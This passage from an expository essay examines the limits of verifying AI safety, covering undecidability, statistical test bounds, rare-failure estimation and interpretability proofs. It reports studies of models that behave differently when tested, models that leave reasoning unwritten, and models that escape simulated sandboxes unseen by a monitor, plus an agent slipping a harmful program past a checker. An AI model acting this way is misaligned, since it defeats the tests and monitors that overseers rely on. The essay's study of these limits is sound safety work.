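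Shortcuts often work for programs that nobody designed to defeat them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 16-step test missed 2.9 percent of them, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The percentages exclude programs that the simulations could not classify as safe or unsafe.

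However long the confidentiality test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs still wrongly rejected after 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Every one published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is plausible for short random programs, but the figures are weak evidence about code written by an AI agent, which is much longer and not random. An agent trying to get a harmful program past a checker might also write the kind of program that the theorem describes.

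### The step to "AI safety cannot be verified"

A common argument takes these theorems much further:

1. Safety is a property of a system's behaviour that some AI systems have and others lack.
2. AI systems are programs that can carry out any computation.
3. No procedure can determine, for every such program, whether it has a given property of this kind.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.

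Rice's theorem establishes the third statement but not the fourth. It says that every procedure fails on some program, not that every procedure fails on the same program. A program that prints the number 5 and stops is obviously safe, although it belongs to the class that the theorem covers.

A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, so undecidability results don't apply to it. Suppose the question is whether one particular program ever calls delete_file. Either a procedure that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Verifying a particular model therefore depends on whether anyone can find a proof.

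Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that for any sound proof system that can express enough arithmetic, some safe programs cannot be proved safe within that system. The program q is an example if the certificates it searches for are proofs in the system. But q can still be proved safe outside the system by adding only the assumption that the system is sound.

For some programs, nobody has a proof of any kind, as with a program that calls delete_file only if it finds a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Pérez-Acle's version uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026. A proof of it would show that the program is safe, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that such a proof doesn't exist. If neither a proof nor a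 refutation were possible, there would be a further question of whether the safety claim was true or false at all. The philosopher Michael Dummett raised this question about such statements in general.

The second premise is also doubtful. A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it cannot loop forever. A deployed language model also has a maximum input length and fixed-width arithmetic, so it falls under the decidable cases in the table. The premise is closer to the truth for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, but even that agent has finite memory.

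Engineers also choose which programs to run. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable set that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. The eBPF verifier, for example, lets extensions into the core of an operating system only if it can prove they are safe.

The gatekeeper may also reject safe programs. Among very small models with three internal states, a check that rejected any model whose description contained the forbidden operation admitted 71.9 percent of the safe ones. With five states, it admitted 47.3 percent. The share of safe models rejected may be much higher for large learned models, because ordinary training does not make them easy to prove safe. A gatekeeper that required a proof might have to reject every language model that people currently find useful. This would be a serious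 practical problem, but it would result from the size of the models and the difficulty of writing specifications rather than from Rice's theorem.

### Systems that are certain to halt

In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by design. According to Gumbau Mezquita, developers would build only finite AI systems that are certain to halt, so that a verifier could in principle check them exhaustively.

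Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs p for n steps, and calls delete_file if p has halted by then. It always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when p never halts. Transformer encoders also halt on every text, but questions about them are still undecidable if the texts can have any length. The proposal works only because it also limits the inputs. Pérez-Acle says that Melo and colleagues study systems with fixed-length inputs, which can be evaluated exactly. The number of possible inputs is still a problem.

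Gumbau Mezquita objects that an exhaustive check covers only one finite machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements in a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure. This result is connected to halting because any run that halts fits into some finite amount of memory, so a program never halts exactly when it cannot complete its run on any finite machine, however large.

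But a company that runs a model on particular computers doesn't need a guarantee about machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that questions about any one fixed, finite structure are decidable, though some require too much computation to answer. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast in every case, and presents this as a sharper version of a limit Agarwal described for statistical certification. A verifier can still be sound and fast if it sometimes returns "unknown".

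### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita demands a wider guarantee because an artificial general intelligence could rewrite itself, so a certificate for today's version would not cover tomorrow's. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each system into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if this rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no procedure can determine for every system whether its safety status will stay the same after the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

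The theorem doesn't support this conclusion for every kind of self-modification. Suppose the robot that uses f can propose new networks for itself, but a fixed program installs one only after using interval arithmetic to prove that its output is at least 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1. The robot's behaviour can change any number of times, and the safety claim remains true after each change. The theorem does not apply, because this rule never turns a safe controller into an unsafe one. The guarantee requires that the robot cannot modify the fixed program.

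Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions of this kind as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The robot does make such a sacrifice to remain safe over time, since it will reject some safe networks for which interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. But this doesn't show that the robot must stop changing.

The paper also argues that a second AI system could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because auditing a general system would require an equally general supervisor, which would then need a supervisor of its own. One of Pérez-Acle's results partly supports this: a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself. But that result applies to a checker that must judge every program correctly without help. If the supervised system has to supply a proof, the checker can be a few hundred lines long, however large that system is.

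## What statistical testing establishes

Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, but anyone who can use a model can test it. Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that the specification holds for every input, but it can support the weaker claim that the specification fails for at most a certain share of inputs drawn from a given distribution. Such a limit, stated with a confidence level, is a statistical guarantee.

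### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. One random input then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5 percent satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

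After n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on a model's failure rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 such tests, a tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on at most 0.3 percent of inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

The 95 percent refers to the testing method. A model that fails on more than 0.3 percent of inputs has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95 percent chance of being within the limit. If a company tests twenty models that all fail slightly too often, about one will pass, and the claim that it is within the limit will be false.

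Testers can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate when some tests fail. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses intervals with both a lower and an upper limit and splits the 5 percent chance of error equally between them, so its upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3.7/n.

### What a clean record leaves open

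Because of its notch, g fails on about 0.11 percent of inputs drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The probability that 1,000 random tests all miss the notch is (1 − 0.0011)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about a third. A tester needs about 2,700 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

As g shows, a low failure rate does not imply the universal claim, and neither does a rate of exactly zero. If the robot's sensor rounds every reading to two decimal places, no reading falls inside the notch, so g never fails in use. It still violates its specification at 0.701. The failure rate is also zero for a program that outputs 0 when x is exactly 0.701 and f(x) otherwise, if x is drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 1, because the probability of drawing exactly 0.701 is zero.

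If the domain is finite and every input in it can occur, a failure rate of zero does imply that the property holds for every input. But random sampling is an inefficient way to establish this. If a program fails on just one of the 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, and each is equally likely, a tester needs about 3.2 billion random draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. Testing every number once takes a third as many runs and is certain to find the failure.

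### When the limit does not hold

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is correct only if the tests are independent. Suppose a tester picks ten prompts at random and writes 100 versions of each. If all versions of a prompt pass or fail together, the 1,000 clean results amount to only ten tests, and the limit is 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Developers who fix a model after each failure and rerun the same tests have a similar problem, because they have fitted the final version to those tests.

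The limit also applies only if inputs in use are drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A change in how they are drawn is called distribution shift. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the limit, so a limit of 0.3 percent becomes 3 percent when k is 10. But if a robot's sensor always reads between 0.7005 and 0.7015 in use, these readings are 1,000 times as likely as in the tests, and the limit becomes a useless 300 percent. The limit would also not apply to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

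Engineers knew of this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini remark in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. With language models, even a small change of wording can change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but for one of the 25 rewordings the estimate was 19 percent.

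Tests of AI agents can also differ from real use in where the agent starts. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps, developers often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be concluded if the agent fails every test. In its example, there are four milestones with ten tests each, and the claim is that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. With 97.5 percent confidence, the results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has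 happened before, and the tests do not check this.

Statistical testing also depends on a judge recognising failures. If the judge misses half of them at random, 1,000 tests with no reported failures put an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the true failure rate. But if the judge always misses one type of failure, no number of tests can bound how often that type occurs. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as judges, warn that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm without the judge noticing.

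Finally, an attacker can search for an input that makes the network fail and then reuse it. Guessing random numbers finds the notch in g after about 900 tries on average. The attacker can then enter 0.701 every time, so a network that fails on 0.11 percent of inputs in ordinary use fails on all of them under attack. A statistical guarantee about ordinary use therefore gives no protection against an attacker.

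### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems need extremely low failure rates. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Two papers argued in 1993 that testing cannot show that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the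 first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Running the tests faster than real time shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so it must not fail on more than about 3 in every 10¹⁵ inputs. By the 3/n rule, showing this requires about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure, which would take 34 years at a million tests a second.

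Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. The first is to track a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. They fitted a trend to one program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent. According to the trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

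The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

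Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should expect it to survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

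### Evidence from before the test

An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can conclude much more. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), recommends considering the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no relevant fault. Good design and mathematical proof are evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate.

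Suppose that before any testing, engineers are 90 percent sure that a controller has no fault, but have no idea how often it would fail if it had one. It then passes 5,000 tests. Let s be the probability that a faulty controller would survive 5,000 uses. The probability that the controller is faulty, passes the tests and then fails within the next 5,000 uses is 0.1·s(1 − s). The probability that it passes the tests is 0.9 + 0.1·s. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a controller that has passed will fail in the next 5,000 uses, which is at most about 2.6 percent for any value of s. An observer with no prior opinion would put the chance at 50 percent. The engineers can also be at least 90 percent sure that the controller will never fail, which no number of clean tests could justify on its own.

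However, the engineers' 90 percent confidence in the proof is partly guesswork because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The tests do little to correct that confidence if the possible faults are very rare.

The 2011 article also corrects a common misreading of the original paper, which other researchers had cited as showing that no one could ever support a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit, because it depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the judge's reliability had become more important. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least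 one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, engineers can choose a failure rate and widen a model's answers until the answers meet that rate, instead of measuring the rate the model already has.

Suppose the robot has a second network that estimates how far away a person is. Engineers compare 99 of its estimates with the true distances and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.2 metres, the robot reports every later estimate as a range extending 0.2 metres either side of it. When the next error is ranked with the first 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th of the old errors, in which case the range contains the true distance.

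This works for any model, however bad, though the ranges may be too wide to be useful. The new case must come from the same source as the 99 old ones, so the guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. The 95 percent is an average over cases, so if 5 percent of the robot's measurements come from dark rooms, the ranges could be wrong in every dark room and right everywhere else. It is also an average over possible sets of 99 measurements, and a little under half of these sets would give ranges that are right less than 95 percent of the time.

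### Randomised smoothing

Another method uses random samples to support a universal claim about a small region. Given a picture, a smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. The noise in each of the picture's numbers follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture within a distance of

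R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The label's probability falls the most if every copy with a different label lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 1 can reduce the probability from 99 percent to as low as 63 percent, and a change of 1.16 can reduce it to as low as 50 percent.

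Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester has to estimate it. The tester chooses a label from a first batch of noisy copies, then runs the model on a second batch. If all 299 copies in the second batch get that label, the zero-failure bound shows with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99. The radius grows slowly with more copies, and even a million that all got the label would extend it only to about 2.26.

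The tester can be 95 percent confident that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within 1.16 of the original. This claim covers infinitely many pictures, including any that an attacker might choose within that distance. Distribution shift does not affect it, because the tester generates the noise, which does not depend on how people use the classifier. The tester cannot be certain of the claim, because the 299 copies may be unrepresentative by chance.

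Smoothing helps even with g. Suppose the robot adds noise with σ = 0.5 to its reading many times, runs g on each noisy reading and uses the median output. When the original reading is 0.5, about 98.5 percent of the noisy readings give an output of at least 0.4. If 985 out of 1,000 do so in a test, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true share is at least 97.7 percent, which gives a radius of about 1. The median is then at least 0.4 for every reading from about −0.5 to 1.5, including 0.701.

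On its own, g still outputs −0.701 at that reading. The guarantee applies to a new system, in which the noise has smoothed out the notch and some useful detail. The guarantee also assumes an exact median, but a real robot can take the median of only finitely many noisy copies, which adds a small chance of error each time.

### Rare failures of language models

People send language models billions of queries a day. A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean three million failures per billion answers, so developers need to know about much rarer failures.

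Testing each prompt once misses many prompts that can produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

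In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would give a certain bad answer, even if it never gave that answer. They then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of about 1 in 9 million, and the worst in 1,000 about 1 in 160,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −16 and −12. The method assumes that the logarithm is multiplied by the same factor, here 0.75, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It therefore predicts −9 for the worst query in 10,000 and −6.75 for the worst in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 850. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in each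 test.

In one study, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities.

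These forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not guarantees, because nothing ensures that the trend will continue. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which left out other answers with the same dangerous content.

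Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. For example, if a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely in the altered model, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But the estimate can be far too low if the altered model almost never produces some harmful answer that the original produces.

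In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues train the altered model instead, and check their estimates against known probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2, using 128 samples per estimate after training, 95 percent of their estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These events were simple, such as whether a certain token appears, because researchers can calculate their true probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the model unaltered and use more of their samples on half-finished answers that seem likely to turn out badly. Estimates can also be too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports this as the main error of one method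 based on a model's internal activity.

Testers of commercial models usually see only the outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reach rare failures in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and so on, four stages reach prompts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this method to find prompts that made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, and changing it changed the estimates substantially. They therefore say that their figures are for comparing models and do not show how often users will see such answers.

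Even for a single prompt, researchers may be able to narrow the probability of a harmful answer only to a very wide range. In one experiment, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* tested a small Llama model on a request for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one below about 5 percent. A search through possible answers with the same budget proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The true value could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

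## Models that pass the same tests, and what looking inside them adds

The network g passes the same eleven tests as f, although f meets the safety specification and g violates it. This is a case of underdetermination, where more than one theory fits the same evidence. A tester who can only run a model sees finitely many inputs and outputs, which either a safe model or an unsafe one could have produced. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. Once the tester has finished with f, we can build a network that differs from f only between the tested inputs. It would have given the same outputs, so the tester would have chosen the same inputs for it.

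The argument assumes that the tester knows nothing else about the model. If the tester also knows that the output never changes by more than 12 times the change in the input, the eleven tests prove the universal claim. Every x from 0 to 1 lies within 0.05 of a tested input, where the output is at least 1, so the output at x is at least 1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.4. The tester can't get such a limit from the tests but can calculate one from the parameters. Adding up the steepest slopes of f's terms gives a limit of 3, whereas g has a slope of 2001 inside its notch.

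Training may also favour either the safe or the unsafe models, so underdetermination doesn't make them equally likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss singular learning theory, which gives each solution a score after n training examples: n times its average error, plus λ times ln n, where λ measures the solution's complexity. Lower scores are better. If two solutions fit equally well and their λ values differ by 1, the theory makes the simpler one about n times as likely, or 1,000 times as likely after 1,000 examples. A simpler solution can score better even if it fits worse. If its average error is 0.01 higher and its λ is 10 lower, it stays ahead until about 9,000 examples. This is a problem if the intended behaviour is the more complex solution. But the theory describes an idealised form of learning, and actual training may not find the solutions it favours.

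### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable here means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the number of parameters. Any two of these properties are possible together. A solver that checks every case is sound and complete but can be very slow. Interval arithmetic is sound and fast but sometimes returns "unknown" for a true claim. A program that always returns "holds" is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also accepts every false claim.

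Agarwal's main example is a model with a single parameter θ. For inputs from 0 to 1, h(x) is 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the inputs, so it is aligned when θ is at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

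The paper gives two separate arguments for the trilemma. The first starts from the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks and, for systems that can carry out any computation, from Rice's theorem. The second is that a fast verifier has time to run the model on only finitely many inputs, and some aligned model and some misaligned model agree on all of them. The verifier must give both models the same verdict, so it either accepts the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

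The query argument works only if the verifier can only run the model. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the model itself, so the verifier can also read the parameters. In the example, it can compare θ with 0.05, which takes one step and gives the right answer for every θ without running the model.

A tester who can't see θ does almost as well by entering 0.05. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so a tester who accepts only models that output 1 wrongly rejects just the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal calculates that after n queries a sound tester must wrongly reject all the aligned models in an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But Agarwal fixes the queries before choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned, whereas a tester normally knows the specification before choosing the tests.

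A fast method for every problem in NP would give a sound, complete and fast verifier for ReLU networks and linear specifications, because deciding whether any input violates such a specification is itself a problem in NP. The verifier would work from the network's parameters, so the number of queries would be irrelevant. Agarwal also claims that the query argument would still hold if such a method were found, but it would not hold for these networks and specifications.

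The argument from NP-completeness is enough on its own to establish the trilemma for ReLU networks if, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists. The claim that a second obstacle would block even a verifier with full access to the model does not hold. That obstacle does exist for a tester with black-box access, who sees only outputs, and it is the same underdetermination that f and g illustrate.

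Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the query argument either. Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then applied interval arithmetic to smaller squares inside it. This proved the claim for squares covering up to 49 percent of the area. For the whole square, it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002. Interval arithmetic uses the network's weights and makes no queries, so the proof fell short because the bounds were loose, not because inputs were untested. Splitting the square, as we split the domain of f, might have tightened the bounds.

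These objections don't undermine Agarwal's practical advice that anyone who makes a safety claim should say which of the three properties they have given up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

A tester who keeps trying random inputs will eventually find the notch in g, but if a model behaves differently during tests, more tests of the same kind may never reveal the difference. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the format of the questions, even if the model doesn't understand what a test is.

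Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- the tests cover only finitely many conversations
- models can react to signals that are correlated with testing
- there are two models that behave identically in every tested conversation but differently in others

No test of behaviour can therefore tell those two models apart, because identical behaviour produces identical data. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a well-behaved model has such a double, and the theorem doesn't show that training ever produces one. The proof doesn't require evaluation awareness, because f and g are already such a pair. Evaluation awareness matters because it could make the two models differ systematically in real use, where the difference does most harm.

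A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large that difference can be. Agents cross a grid to reach a goal and must avoid lava. Guardrails always surround a bridge in the tests, but are present only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs, the careful agent failed 0.009 percent of the tests and the other 0.008 percent. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other 48.4 percent. The zero-failure bound and similar limits would be useless here, although a tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the problem quickly.

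Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let I be the information that all the agent's observations together give about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and real use are equally common. The probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If I is 0.0002 nats, the limit is 0.02, so an agent that fails at most 0.3 percent of the time in tests fails at most 2.3 percent of the time in real use. If the agent can always recognise a test, I is 0.69 nats and the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

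Requiring an I of 0.0002 is demanding because even the best possible guesser, given everything the agent observes, could then correctly tell tests from real use at most about 51 percent of the time. Testers would have to remove even clues they had not noticed.

Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to behave this way, outputting the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. It chose the right label for every new prompt in the test set. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, only 15.9 percent of 2,880 outputs had the right label, and two thirds had no valid label. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but this one was trained to switch and was easy to expose.

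### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model read it. This could help distinguish two models that give the same answers for different reasons. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that this oversight is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as the degree to which a monitor can catch an AI agent's misbehaviour. They tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

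According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

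The researchers also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

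Since the models were following instructions, these results don't show how often a model would hide its reasoning or evade a monitor without being told to. But they do make clean written reasoning weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a model can do difficult work without writing it down, a safe model and an unsafe one could produce the same written reasoning as well as the same answers. 凤凰网科技 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

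### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Reading θ settles Agarwal's example because that one number explains everything the model does. Nobody can understand a large network by reading its parameters one at a time, but a short account of how the network works might serve the same purpose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such accounts by working out which parts of a trained network do what.

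Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an account of this kind into proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each transformer, they wanted to prove a lower bound b on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Running a transformer on every input gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

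The transformers turned out to use a simple method. They give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most.

The first way to shorten the proof uses the fact that attention adds up a separate contribution from each number. For a given last number and a given wrong answer, the right answer scores higher than the wrong one if the four contributions have a positive total. For example, if we ignore the order of the first three numbers, which has little effect, the total for 50, 20, 30, 10 is the average of the totals for 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. If both of those totals are positive, so is their average. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It proves an accuracy of 95.3 percent rather than 99.92 percent, because an input counts as correct only if the model gets all the related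 simpler inputs right, whatever their order.

A shorter proof also uses the account of what the transformer learned. Because the transformer gives small numbers little attention, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each harms the output as much as the worst of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
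| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use simpler approximations of some weights | 2 million | 61.0% |

Like the interval bounds for f, the shorter proofs are loose because they add separate worst cases for two quantities that depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving most of the shared dependence into one of the two quantities before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the proof that treats small numbers as a group establishes an accuracy of only 34.9 percent.

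Proofs of the same type also tended to give better bounds for the transformers that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge such accounts, recommends compact proofs because a tight bound suggests that an account is accurate and a short proof suggests that it is simple.

This test is much stricter than the usual one, in which researchers switch off the parts of a network that their account leaves out and check whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues switched off a part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy hardly changed. In a proof, they had to allow for the worst effect such a part could have on any input, rather than just leave it out.

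These allowances are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. If each of 20 layers could double an error in the worst case, the proof would have to allow for an error about a million times larger in the output, even if errors usually cancel out. Gross and colleagues had this problem in a network with only one layer. When they approximated four sets of weights separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof established almost nothing about accuracy.

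The claims are also weaker than a universal safety claim. With an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent, the transformer could still be wrong on almost 800,000 inputs, and the proof does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular one of them.

### Reasons short of proof

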